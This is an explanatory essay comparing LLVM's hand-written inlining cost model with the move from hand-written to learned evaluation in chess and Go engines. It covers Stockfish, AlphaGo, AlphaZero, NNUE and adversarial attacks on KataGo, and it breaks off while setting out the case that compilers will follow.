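# Will learned models outperform hand-written optimising compilers? The chess and Go precedent and the evidence so far

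## How optimising compilers and game engines make decisions

An optimising compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. Along the way, it rewrites the program to run faster or take less space, without changing what it computes. Many of its choices about how to rewrite the program rest on rules of thumb that engineers wrote by hand and adjusted over decades. Chess and Go programs used to work in much the same way. Experts wrote the formulas that scored a position, until formulas learned from data replaced them, first in Go and then in chess. Compiler developers disagree about whether the same will happen in compilers, partly because they use "outperform" in different senses.

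### From source code to machine code

LLVM is the open-source compiler framework used by the Rust compiler and by Clang, a widely used C and C++ compiler. *A whirlwind tour of the LLVM optimizer* (Popov, 2023) divides a compiler into a front end, a middle end and a back end. The front end translates source code into an intermediate representation (IR), the form the program takes while the compiler transforms it. LLVM's IR looks like machine code for an imaginary processor with unlimited storage slots. The middle end rewrites the IR, and the back end turns the result into instructions for a particular chip.

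The middle end rewrites the program in passes, each of which does one kind of job. LLVM's documentation separates analysis passes, which only collect information, from transform passes, which change the program. One transform pass might delete calculations whose results are never used, and another might move a calculation out of a loop so that it runs once instead of every time the loop repeats.

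A compiler's rewrite is legal if the new code computes the same result as the old code on every allowed input, and profitable if the new code is better. For an integer x, shifting the bits one place to the right is much faster than a division instruction, so replacing x / 2 with a shift looks profitable. Both give 3 for x = 7, but for x = −3 the C language requires −1 and the shift gives −2. The replacement is therefore legal only where an earlier analysis has established that x can't be negative. Elsewhere the compiler has to add a correction.

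It is easy to tell whether the optimisation in that example is profitable, but often it isn't. *Machine Learning in Compilers*, a set of lecture slides (Mendis, 2022), separates optimisations whose steps are always profitable from those whose steps may not be. Optimisations in the second group mostly exclude one another. Deleting unused calculations belongs to the first group, while most of the argument about learned models concerns the second.

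### Choices with no cheap right answer

Inlining replaces a function call with the body of the called function. This avoids the jump, the passing of arguments and the return, but the larger gain usually comes from later passes, which can now simplify the caller and the copied body together. The blog post *Inlining* (2025) gives the example of a function that changes the case of a letter, with a flag for upper or lower. Once the compiler has copied the body to a place where the flag is always "upper", it can drop the lower-case code. Inlining can also make the program larger, since each inlined call makes another copy of the body, and a program that outgrows the processor's fast instruction memory slows down.

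Register allocation determines which values stay in registers, the processor's few fast storage slots. An ordinary PC processor has traditionally had 16 general-purpose registers, and values that don't fit are moved to slower memory and loaded back when needed. Instruction scheduling determines the order of instructions. If a load from memory takes five cycles to deliver its value, the compiler tries to fill the gap with unrelated work. These choices can conflict, because inlining and schedules that start many calculations early both increase the number of values in use at once, which makes register allocation harder.

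The order of the passes also matters. Inlining before simplification exposes more code to simplify, while simplifying first makes some functions small enough to inline. Mendis puts the number of orders for N passes at N!, which for 20 passes is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and real compilers also run some passes more than once. Inlining decisions alone create many possibilities. If a program has 100 calls that the compiler may or may not inline, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, about 10³⁰, and someone would have to run them to know which is fastest.

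Wang and O'Boyle (2018), in *Machine Learning in Compiler Optimisation*, call "optimisation" something of a misnomer, because for most of the field's history compiler writers dismissed finding the optimum as unrealistic. Lopes and Regehr (2018), in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, add that compile time must not grow too much and the output must never be wrong. So compilers use heuristics, rules that quickly make a decent decision but don't guarantee the best one.

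### One inlining decision in LLVM

LLVM's rule for inlining is in the source file *InlineCost.cpp*, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Before doing any arithmetic, LLVM rules out some calls because inlining them would be illegal or because the programmer has forbidden it. For example, LLVM won't inline a function that uses processor features its caller lacks, or one that the linker may later replace with a different version.

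For the rest, LLVM computes a cost and inlines the call if the cost is below a threshold. The cost starts below zero because inlining removes the call. LLVM subtracts 5 for each ordinary argument, 5 for the call instruction and a further call penalty of 25, so a call with two arguments starts at −40. It then adds 5 for every instruction in the called function that it expects to survive inlining, except returns and unconditional jumps, which add nothing. The default threshold is 225, and it rises by half, rounded down to 337, if the function is a single run of code with no branches.

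Suppose a function takes a number and a true-or-false flag. It has 60 instructions that count: 10 that always run, one of them a branch on the flag, then 20 if the flag is true or 30 if it is false. At a call where the flag could be either, the cost is

60 × 5 − 40 = 260,

which is above 225, so the call stays. At another call the programmer has written "true" for the flag. LLVM sees that the branch will disappear and the 30 instructions behind it will never run. That leaves 29 instructions in a straight line, and

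29 × 5 − 40 = 105,

which is well below 337. LLVM inlines this one. It's a decent piece of reasoning for a rule this cheap, and it captures a good part of what makes inlining worthwhile.

The inlining threshold depends on what the compiler knows about the call and on the compiler's settings, with separate values for speed and for size. The example below works through the numbers for a two-argument function with a branch and no loop.

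| Situation | Threshold | Largest function inlined |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 225 | 52 instructions |
| -O3 (optimise hard for speed) | 250 | 57 |
| -Os (optimise for size) | 50 | 17 |
| -Oz (optimise harder for size) | 5 | 8 |
| Programmer's hint to inline | 325 | 72 |
| Call that rarely runs | 45 | 16 |
| Call that a sampled profile marks as hot | 3,000 | 607 |

The compiler also applies a credit of 15,000 to a private function with only one remaining call, because it can delete the original after inlining, which almost always shrinks the program.

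The rule can go wrong because it uses size as a stand-in for time. It gives a division and an addition the same cost of 5, although the LLVM table of Haswell processor timings that Mendis reproduces lists 98 cycles for a 64-bit division and one for some simple bit operations. The cost also ignores how often a loop inside the function repeats. A 50-instruction function that loops a million times qualifies for inlining, although this saves only one call. The 60-instruction function above, called a million times from a loop, does not qualify at the default setting. At -O3, LLVM addresses this by raising the threshold to 525 for calls that it estimates will run at least 60 times per entry to the surrounding function, though without a profile that estimate is also a guess.

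LLVM also decides on calls more or less one at a time, and one decision can spoil the next. Suppose foo calls bar and bar calls baz, always with two arguments. Bar has 40 instructions including its call to baz, and baz has 30. A call inside a function's body adds 40 in this case, so bar costs 39 × 5 + 40 − 40 = 195, and LLVM could inline it into foo. Baz costs 110, so LLVM could inline it into bar. But LLVM works from the innermost function outwards. Once baz is inside bar, bar has 69 instructions and costs 305, which is too much to inline into foo. If the call from foo to bar is the one in the hot loop, LLVM has made the wrong choice. LLVM has a check that can postpone the inner decision to avoid this. The test file *last-call-bonus.ll* exists because the 15,000 credit used to distort that check.

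Finally, LLVM's developers write in a comment beside the bonuses that these constants "evolved over time by accident" as much as on principle, and that they would like something more scientific. The threshold needs a multiplier of 11 on AMD's graphics processors, so Tian (2024), in *Allow targets to adjust LastCallToStaticBonus*, set the credit for a last remaining call to 165,000 to match that multiplier. Wang and O'Boyle write that developers generally choose weights and thresholds by experience or trial and error, that the best threshold differs from program to program, and that tuning for a single processor design can take months or years.

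### Search and evaluation in a game engine

A chess engine has no formula for the best move either, so it looks ahead. It generates the legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. With around 35 legal moves in a typical position, four moves by each side make more than two trillion lines of play. The engine therefore stops well short of the end of the game and uses an evaluation function to score each position where it stops. A traditional hand-written evaluation function adds 1 for each pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, subtracts the same for the opponent's pieces, and then adjusts for factors such as an exposed king. The engine works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself.

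Searching further ahead makes up for a crude evaluation. Suppose a knight can take a pawn, but the opponent can then take the knight. The position scores +1 right after the capture but −2 one move later, so an engine that searches that extra move will prefer a quiet move that scores 0. Go engines sample promising lines instead of examining nearly all of them, but they also have to evaluate positions they can't play to the end.

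LLVM's inlining rule, like pawn counting in a chess engine, adds up small whole numbers that experts picked and then adjusted. The main difference is that a chess engine applies its formula to millions of positions and compares the results, whereas LLVM's inliner mostly applies its formula once and commits to the result. A little search would catch mistakes like the one with foo, bar and baz.

### How far the comparison holds

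Mendis teaches optimisation and games with the same diagram of a state, a valid action, a new state and a reward. For games the reward is a win or a loss, and for compilers it is speed of execution. In one example, a program has three independent divisions and the processor has an instruction that does two at once. The compiler can pair any two and leave the third alone. Choosing the pair is a lot like choosing a move in a game, because it determines which of the later subtractions can reuse the packed result.

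| Game engine | Compiler |
|---|---|
| Position | Program, held as IR |
| Move | Rewrite |
| Rules of the game | Legality |
| Evaluation function | Cost model, the part that estimates how fast or large code will be |
| Search | Often none; sometimes trial of many settings or rewrites |
| Win, draw or loss | Run time or size |

Game engines and compilers differ most in their rules. A chess program can list every legal move almost instantly, but no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always compute the same thing. This is a theorem, so more computing power doesn't help. Compilers therefore apply only kinds of rewrite that engineers have already argued are safe, and they use analyses like the one that rules out negative x to check that a rewrite is safe in a particular case. A system that writes arbitrary code loses that protection and needs another safeguard.

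A compiler's results are also harder to judge than a game engine's. Checkmate is unambiguous, but a program's run time depends on the machine, the input data and whatever else the computer is doing, and an ordinary compiler gets no measurement of how fast its output ran. Code size is easier to judge because the compiler can count the bytes. A compiler has no opponent, so "winning" has no meaning until someone chooses a rival to compare it with. It also has far less time for each decision. An engine may take minutes over one move, while a compiler has to make thousands of decisions in seconds.

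### Baselines

The baseline is the compiler setting or hand-tuned code against which researchers report a speed-up. A speed-up of 1.25× means that the baseline takes 1.25 times as long as the new code. The most common baseline is -O3, a fixed sequence of passes with thresholds set for speed. For code size, the baseline is usually -Oz. Both settings treat every program the same way, so the code they produce is far from the best possible.

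Profile-guided optimisation is a stronger baseline for learned models to beat. The developer runs the program on typical inputs, records which parts run often, and compiles it again using those records. With detailed counts, LLVM mostly stops using the simple threshold for hot calls. It divides the cycles it expects to save by the growth in code size, then inlines the call if the ratio is high and leaves it alone if the ratio is low.

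Compilers normally handle each source file separately, so they can't inline a function whose body is in another file. Link-time optimisation delays part of the work until the compiler can see the whole program. Lee, Hoag and Lanza (2022) report in *Inlining for Size* that mobile app developers compile mainly with -Oz, use profiles to balance size against speed, and add ThinLTO, a scalable form of link-time optimisation, for large apps. They still judged ThinLTO's inlining for size to be suboptimal.

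Autotuning doesn't use a cost model. A tuner compiles the program with many combinations of settings, runs or scores each version, and keeps the best. The result can be hard to beat on that program, but as Wang and O'Boyle point out, it doesn't provide a rule for optimising others. It is unclear how much performance ordinary compilers miss. When a reader of Regehr's blog asked how much better compilers could do with ten times the compile time and no new research, the reply was that nobody really knows.

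The speed-up reported for a learned method can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a program takes 1.00 seconds at -O3, 0.85 with profile-guided optimisation, and 0.80 with a learned method. The learned method is 1.25× faster than -O3 but only about 1.06× faster than profile-guided optimisation, which has been available for decades. Baselines also vary with the build. *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining* (2025) found that the share of functions inlined varies substantially between applications and between build configurations.

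### Three things "outperform" can mean

The closest parallel to chess is a learned policy, a neural network that makes a compiler decision in place of a hand-written heuristic. Wang and O'Boyle describe two ways to build learning into a compiler. A model can estimate how good each option is and let the compiler pick the best, or it can predict the best option directly. Either way, the existing passes still carry out the rewrite and check that it is legal, so a bad prediction may make the program slower or larger but shouldn't make it incorrect. LLVM can already use a neural network to decide what to inline, and *InlineCost.cpp* computes the network's inputs. Outperforming here means beating the same compiler with its usual heuristic, without making compilation much slower.

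Direct generation is more ambitious, because the model itself writes the low-level code, either from the source or by improving the compiler's output. It can find code that no sequence of existing compiler passes would produce, but that code may be fast and wrong, so a measured speed-up means little until someone has shown that the code does the same job as the original. The fair comparison is with the best available code for the task, which for matrix multiplication on a GPU may be a library that specialists spent years tuning rather than the output of -O3.

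A model can also write source code for the compiler. It might propose a few dozen lines of C++ to replace the inlining formula, which engineers then test on real programs and keep if the results improve. The finished compiler contains no neural network, takes no longer to run unless the new formula is slower, and uses a rule that people can read and criticise. If the model writes only the heuristic, the existing code still decides which transformations are legal. If it also writes new rewrites, it can introduce the same kinds of bug that human engineers do. Success would mean that the model had written a better formula than the compiler's engineers, and the compiler would remain in use.

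## How learned evaluation replaced hand-written evaluation in Go and chess

Until 2017, every top chess program scored positions with a hand-written formula. Go programs never had a formula that worked well, and they were the first to become much stronger with learned evaluation. Chess followed a few years later, when the program that became the strongest kept its old search and replaced only its formula with a small neural network.

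### Chess formulas from Shannon to Stockfish

The basic design came from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines of play from the opening position, so a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A program has to stop early and score positions approximately, and Shannon offered this formula:

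f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each letter in Shannon's formula counts something on the board, and Δ means White's count minus Black's. K to P are the pieces, with the king worth 200 so that nothing can make up for losing it. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are all weak, and M is the number of legal moves. Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has one doubled and one isolated pawn, and 30 legal moves to Black's 35. If everything else is equal, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × (30 − 35) = −0.5, slightly in Black's favour. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates, which makes them similar to the constants in LLVM's inliner.

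Shannon also noticed that a formula like this only makes sense in quiet positions, so a program has to play out any exchange of pieces, like the knight's capture of a pawn described earlier, before scoring the position.

IBM's Deep Blue took the same design much further and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, credit its success to custom search chips, massive parallelism, rules for searching some lines more deeply, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. It evaluated up to about 200 million positions a second. The evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. Rich Sutton treats Deep Blue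 as a victory for raw computation in his essay on the "bitter lesson", but Michael Nielsen argues that it was also a victory for chess expertise.

By 2016 the champion program was Stockfish, an open-source engine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how that version evaluated positions. It measured material, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and many other features, multiplied each measurement by a weight and added up the results. Developers chose which features to measure, and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning on data.

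Much of Stockfish's strength came from skipping lines that didn't matter. The basic technique is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the engine has found a move that guarantees White at least +1 however Black replies, and then finds that Black can answer a second move with a reply that leaves White at −7. It can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because White will never play it. This cut can't change the result. Stockfish also made cuts that are only probably safe. In null-move pruning, the engine lets one side skip a turn, and if that side's position is still good enough, it assumes a real move would be even better and stops there. With many such rules, Stockfish searched about 70 million positions a second.

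### Go without an evaluation function

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. The game is much bigger than chess, with around 250 legal moves in a typical position and 150 moves in a game, against about 35 and 80 in chess. Go positions are also hard to evaluate with hand-written rules. Every stone is identical, so programmers can't start from piece values, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. Whether a group of stones survives may depend on a fight that ends dozens of moves later, and a stone on the far side of the board can change the result. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that no scientist was able to find successful heuristics for Go.

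Monte Carlo tree search avoided the problem by judging positions without a formula. The program plays a position out to the end with fast, partly random moves, which is called a rollout, and checks who won. One rollout is weak evidence, but if Black wins 580 out of 1,000, the position is probably somewhat better for Black. The program keeps a tree of the moves it has tried, with the average result of each, and runs more rollouts from moves that have done well. A rollout is closer to running compiled code than to estimating its speed with a cost model, although the moves in a rollout are weak.

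Go programs that used only simple rollouts reached weak amateur level. Programs that combined tree search with a model that predicted experts' moves reached strong amateur level. Pachi, the strongest open-source program of the time, ran 100,000 simulations for each move and ranked 2 dan on an online Go server, the level of a good club player. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat the professional Yoshio Ishida, but only with a head start of four stones.

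### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, kept the tree search and added neural networks to guide it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, started with a policy network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move. They trained it on 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. They then trained a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusting it towards moves that won. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, the copy also won 85% of its games against the Go program Pachi.

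The value network takes a position and estimates who will win, so it corresponds to an evaluation function. The researchers first trained it on complete human games, and it memorised them, because neighbouring positions differ by one stone but share the same final result. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated millions of games of self-play and trained it on only one position from each, 30 million positions in all. The errors were now 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was judging positions instead of recalling games. One run of it was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts played by the strong policy network, and used a 15,000th of the computation.

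AlphaGo's search then combined the pieces. Each move in the tree has an average result Q from the simulations so far, a visit count N, and a prior probability P from the policy network. Each simulation works down the tree by picking the move with the highest value of

Q + kP / (1 + N), where k is the same for every move in the position.

The second term is a bonus for moves that the network considers probable and the search has visited little. With k = 1, a move with Q = 0.52, P = 0.4 and 99 visits scores 0.52 + 0.4/100 = 0.524. A move with Q = 0.51, P = 0.1 and only 4 visits scores 0.51 + 0.1/5 = 0.530, so the search tries that one next. Its bonus shrinks with each visit, and its average Q falls if the results are bad. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

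When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it as V = (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one fast rollout. The researchers tested the value network alone (λ = 0), rollouts alone (λ = 1) and an equal mix (λ = 0.5). The value network alone was stronger than every other Go program, but the equal mix was best, winning at least 95% of its games against the other variants.

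Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, a version running on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero used neither the human games nor the rollouts that the first AlphaGo relied on. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes one network that outputs a vector of move probabilities p and a value v. It was given only the positions of the stones, recent history and the rules. The network started by playing at random and improved by playing itself.

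The key idea is that search can train the network. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and gets a set of search probabilities π, based on how often it visited each move. These are usually much better than the network's own first guess p. After the game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the gap between the predicted result v and the actual result z. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. The third keeps the network's weights θ small, which makes it less likely to memorise games. A better network makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target for the next round.

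After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, which had the same design but also used human games and hand-made features, by 89 games to 11. A copy of the network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network but played worse. Similarly, a compiler model that imitates an existing heuristic very accurately may not produce the fastest code.

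AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. Because the Go board is symmetrical, AlphaGo Zero could also train on rotated and reflected positions. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed this step, allowed for draws, and trained the same algorithm separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero beat the leading shogi program, Elmo, and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Its result in chess caused the most argument.

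### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In the 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. So AlphaZero's far more selective search and its evaluation made up for its much lower speed.

Chess players and engine developers objected to the match conditions almost immediately. *AlphaZero Chess* reports the complaints of Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. He said that each side had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use its code for spending extra time at critical moments. He also said that the version was a year old, that it ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and that its hash table, the memory where an engine stores positions it has already analysed, was far too small for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.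 According to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no opening book, the library of prepared first moves it needs to play at its best. But he thought AlphaZero would still have won, by a smaller margin.

Nakamura also complained that AlphaZero was basically running on a Google supercomputer. It played on one machine with four TPUs, although it had used 5,000 of them to generate its training games. The two sides' hardware was still very different, and Romstad called it a comparison of apples to orangutans. Stockfish can't use a TPU, so nobody could have run the two on equal terms.

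The full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), answered most of this by reporting a new match against Stockfish, set up as in the Top Chess Engine Championship. The table compares the two matches. The rating gap comes from the standard Elo formula, in which a player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win.

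| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | One minute a move | Three hours, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's set-up | 64 threads, 1 GB hash table | 44 processor cores, as in the championship |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Rating gap | About 100 points | About 50 points |

The critics had a point about the size of AlphaZero's margin, which roughly halved in the second match, although that match also used a newly trained AlphaZero. Any who expected Stockfish to win were wrong. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

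### A small network inside the old search

The networks in AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained with AlphaZero's method, were too slow for computers without a GPU or TPU. Alpha-beta search needs an evaluation that runs tens of millions of times a second, and a large network can't do that on an ordinary processor. Shogi programmers solved this by designing an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE. The Stockfish team added one to its program in August 2020.

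The trick is in the network's first layer, which is by far the largest. In a simplified version, the input is a list of 768 switches, one for each combination of 12 kinds of piece (six white, six black) and 64 squares. A switch is on if that piece stands on that square, so at most 32 are on at once. The first layer produces 256 numbers. Each switch has a separate weight for each of these numbers, and each number is the sum of its weights for the switches that are on. To calculate the layer from scratch with 32 pieces on the board, the engine must add up 32 × 256 = 8,192 weights.

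When White moves a knight from g1 to f3, one input switches off, another switches on, and the other 766 stay the same. The engine subtracts the 256 weights for "white knight on g1" and adds the 256 weights for "white knight on f3". This takes 512 operations, instead of 8,192 for a full recalculation. A capture takes 768, because a third input switches off. When the search takes the move back, the engine restores the previous numbers. The later layers, which turn the 256 numbers into a single score, are small enough to recalculate in full each time. Stockfish's actual networks are larger, and their inputs also depend on where the king stands, so a king move takes more operations.

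The score then goes to the same alpha-beta search as before, and nothing else in the engine has to change. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the team trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The network thus learned to estimate the result of such a search without running it.

Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new evaluation cut Stockfish's speed by about half, to over 50 million positions a second. The version with the network was still clearly stronger. In 60,000 fast games on Fishtest, where volunteers' computers test each proposed change, it won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. With eight threads and more time, the gain was 89. AlphaZero's network had already shown what a learned evaluation could do, and NNUE was fast enough to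 use in Stockfish. For compilers, Stockfish's gain is probably the most useful result in this history, because it shows that an evaluation can take twice as long and still improve the program, provided it runs within the time the program has available.

Stockfish didn't drop its hand-written formula right away. Later in August 2020, the developers found that it did better if it used the network only when material was fairly balanced and the old formula elsewhere. When one side is a queen ahead, the formula is enough to tell who is winning. According to the chess programming wiki's page *Stockfish NNUE*, this hybrid was up to 10% faster and gained another 20 points.

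### How much of the gain comes from the network

Stockfish 16 still contained both a hand-written and a neural-network evaluation, so the two could be compared directly. In *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, Pohl (2025) ran the hand-written version through 14,000 games, 1,000 against each of 14 opponents, on one thread with three minutes per game plus one second per move. It was rated 3484, compared with 3779 for the network version, which played 39,000 games. The 295-point gap gives the network version an expected score of about 85% in a match between them. The hand-written version also wasted many more winning chances. By Pohl's measure, about 22% of its draws were bad, compared with 9% for the network version.

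Jörg Oster objected to the conclusion. By the time of Stockfish 16, developers had spent years improving the search with the network in place, and Oster doubted that these improvements also helped the hand-written formula. If he was right, Pohl's comparison favoured the network, because the search had been developed to work with it.

A figure that another forum member posted in the same thread at least partly supports Oster. The last version of Stockfish to rely on the hand-written formula was already on Pohl's list, at 3470, so about three years of work on the search had given the old formula only 14 points. Some of that work must have been specific to the network, and if developers had spent those years adapting the search to the formula instead, the formula would presumably have scored somewhat above 3484. The release notes for Stockfish 12, the first version with the network, also credited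 its jump in strength partly to tuning the rest of the engine.

The original 2020 test has the opposite bias. It put a new network into a search that developers had tuned for the hand-written formula, and the gain was about 90 points. The evaluation by itself probably contributed between 90 and 295 points, but the networks also improved a lot in those three years, so a more exact figure isn't possible. Compiler researchers face the same difficulty when they put a learned cost model into a compiler that engineers have spent 20 years adjusting around the old one. The first measurement may well underestimate the benefit.

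### What people still write in Stockfish

In Stockfish 16.1 (2024), the developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether. They added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which did roughly the job the hand-written evaluation had done in the earlier hybrid version.

Since then, Stockfish's networks have come to depend more and more on Leela. The two projects began working together on training for Stockfish 14. For Stockfish 18 (2026), the team trained on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. Stockfish 19 (2026) uses hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. It gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 over Stockfish 17. It also dropped the small second network, which had been playing some positions badly. Leela's large network is accurate but slow, so it scores the training positions once,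 in advance. Stockfish's small, fast network evaluates hundreds of millions of positions a second on the best hardware. Stockfish's first network was hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela model, according to the blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, but Stockfish still overtook Leela because its search was so much more efficient.

Human chess knowledge has also come back through the choice of network inputs. Stockfish 18 added "threat inputs", which directly encode which pieces are under attack. Stockfish 19 removed some of these and added inputs for pairs of pawns. A network could in principle work all this out from the positions of the pieces, as AlphaZero's did, but a tiny network has little capacity to do so, so well-chosen inputs help. People choose these inputs, but they no longer set the value of a threatened piece by hand.

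Stockfish's search remains a set of explicit rules in C++. One of the main improvements in Stockfish 18 was "Correction History", which uses patterns found during the search to adjust the network's scores. If the network keeps overrating a certain kind of position, the engine lowers its scores for such positions. This is a small piece of learning that happens during play, according to a rule in the code. AlphaZero's search is also hand-written, though it has far fewer special cases than Stockfish's. The network supplies the probabilities and values, but people wrote the formula that combines them with the visit counts.

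Search still matters a great deal. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a version of AlphaGo Zero with no lookahead, which simply played the move its network rated highest. Its Elo rating was 3,055, almost as high as the 3,144 of the AlphaGo that beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0. The full program, with five seconds a move, was rated 5,185. With a gap of over 2,100 points, the Elo formula gives the bare network roughly one win in 200,000 games. A learned policy inside a compiler, which makes each decision once without searching ahead, is in the same position as the bare network.

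### Strong on average, weak in places

A rating is an average over games against ordinary opponents, so a program can have a very high rating and still have weaknesses. The best evidence of this comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which trains by self-play like AlphaZero.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo was searching 4,096 positions a move, far more than the 64 or so needed for superhuman play. The attacker isn't good at Go in general. It gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Amateurs can learn to see this coming, and human players have used the trick against KataGo.

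It would be natural to assume that this is a bug someone can fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing it:

- KataGo's developer had already started some of its training games from positions with rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions a move. A different attacker used a trick without any ring in it, and won 91% against the December 2023 network at 512 positions a move.
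- The researchers then alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A fresh attacker that had never met it won 81% of the time at 512 positions a move, after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing budget.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the design was to blame. The new program played at professional level and lost to ring attacks as well.

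More search helped in most cases, but it didn't eliminate the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays against copies of itself rarely sees the positions it handles worst.

KataGo's situation is in one way harsher than a compiler's, because nobody is normally hunting for programs that a compiler handles badly. But compilers process an enormous variety of code, and some of it will look nothing like the training set. A learned inlining policy that makes a thousand benchmarks 2% faster might make some unusual program three times slower, and the average wouldn't show it. Hand-written rules have bad cases too, as with foo, bar and baz, but a person can read the rule and see why it fails. The KataGo result also suggests that adding the known bad cases to the training data may fix those cases without fixing close variants of them.

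### What fell to learning

The table compares who or what supplies each part of three engines.

| Part | Stockfish, 2016 | AlphaZero | Stockfish 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure in a position | People | Learned | Learned, from inputs that people choose |
| How much each measurement counts | People and automatic tuning | Learned | Learned |
| Which moves to look at | Hand-written rules | Learned probabilities in a hand-written formula | Hand-written rules |
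| How to search | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written |
| Which moves are legal | Hand-written | Hand-written | Hand-written |

Learned evaluation functions completely replaced hand-written ones in both games. Networks also took over choosing which moves to examine in Go and in AlphaZero's chess play, but the strongest chess engine today still uses hand-written rules for that. People still design the search procedure, though it has changed a good deal. The rules of the game were never candidates for replacement, because they are short and exact and a network could only introduce errors.

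The rules and the search also made the learning possible. The rules settle who has won, so AlphaGo Zero could produce millions of correctly labelled games without human help. Search finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network always had a stronger player to learn from. A learned compiler's labels are mostly run times, which are noisy, and it also needs some kind of search to find better choices than its model makes alone.

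## The case that compilers will follow chess and Go

Most people who expect compilers to go the way of chess say so in a sentence or two. Spelled out, the strongest version of their argument has five premises:

1. A compiler deciding what to inline, or which values to keep in registers, picks from an enormous number of legal alternatives by estimating how good they are. A chess engine picks its moves in the same way.
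2. People wrote the compiler's estimates by hand, and many of them are out of date.
3. The computing power and data available for learning better estimates keep growing.
4. Wherever these conditions held before, learned evaluation ended up beating the hand-written kind.
5. Compilers still miss a lot of performance, so a better estimate would make a real difference.

If all five premises are true, learned cost models and policies should eventually replace the hand-written ones. They would decide only which transformations are profitable, and the existing passes would still determine which are legal. The premises don't support the stronger prediction, made by some people, that models will write machine code with no compiler at all.

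The problem of optimising code can be compared to a chess engine's search, but in practice LLVM's inliner hardly searches at all. An advocate can reply that this helps the argument, because chess engines got much of their strength from looking ahead and compilers have barely used it.

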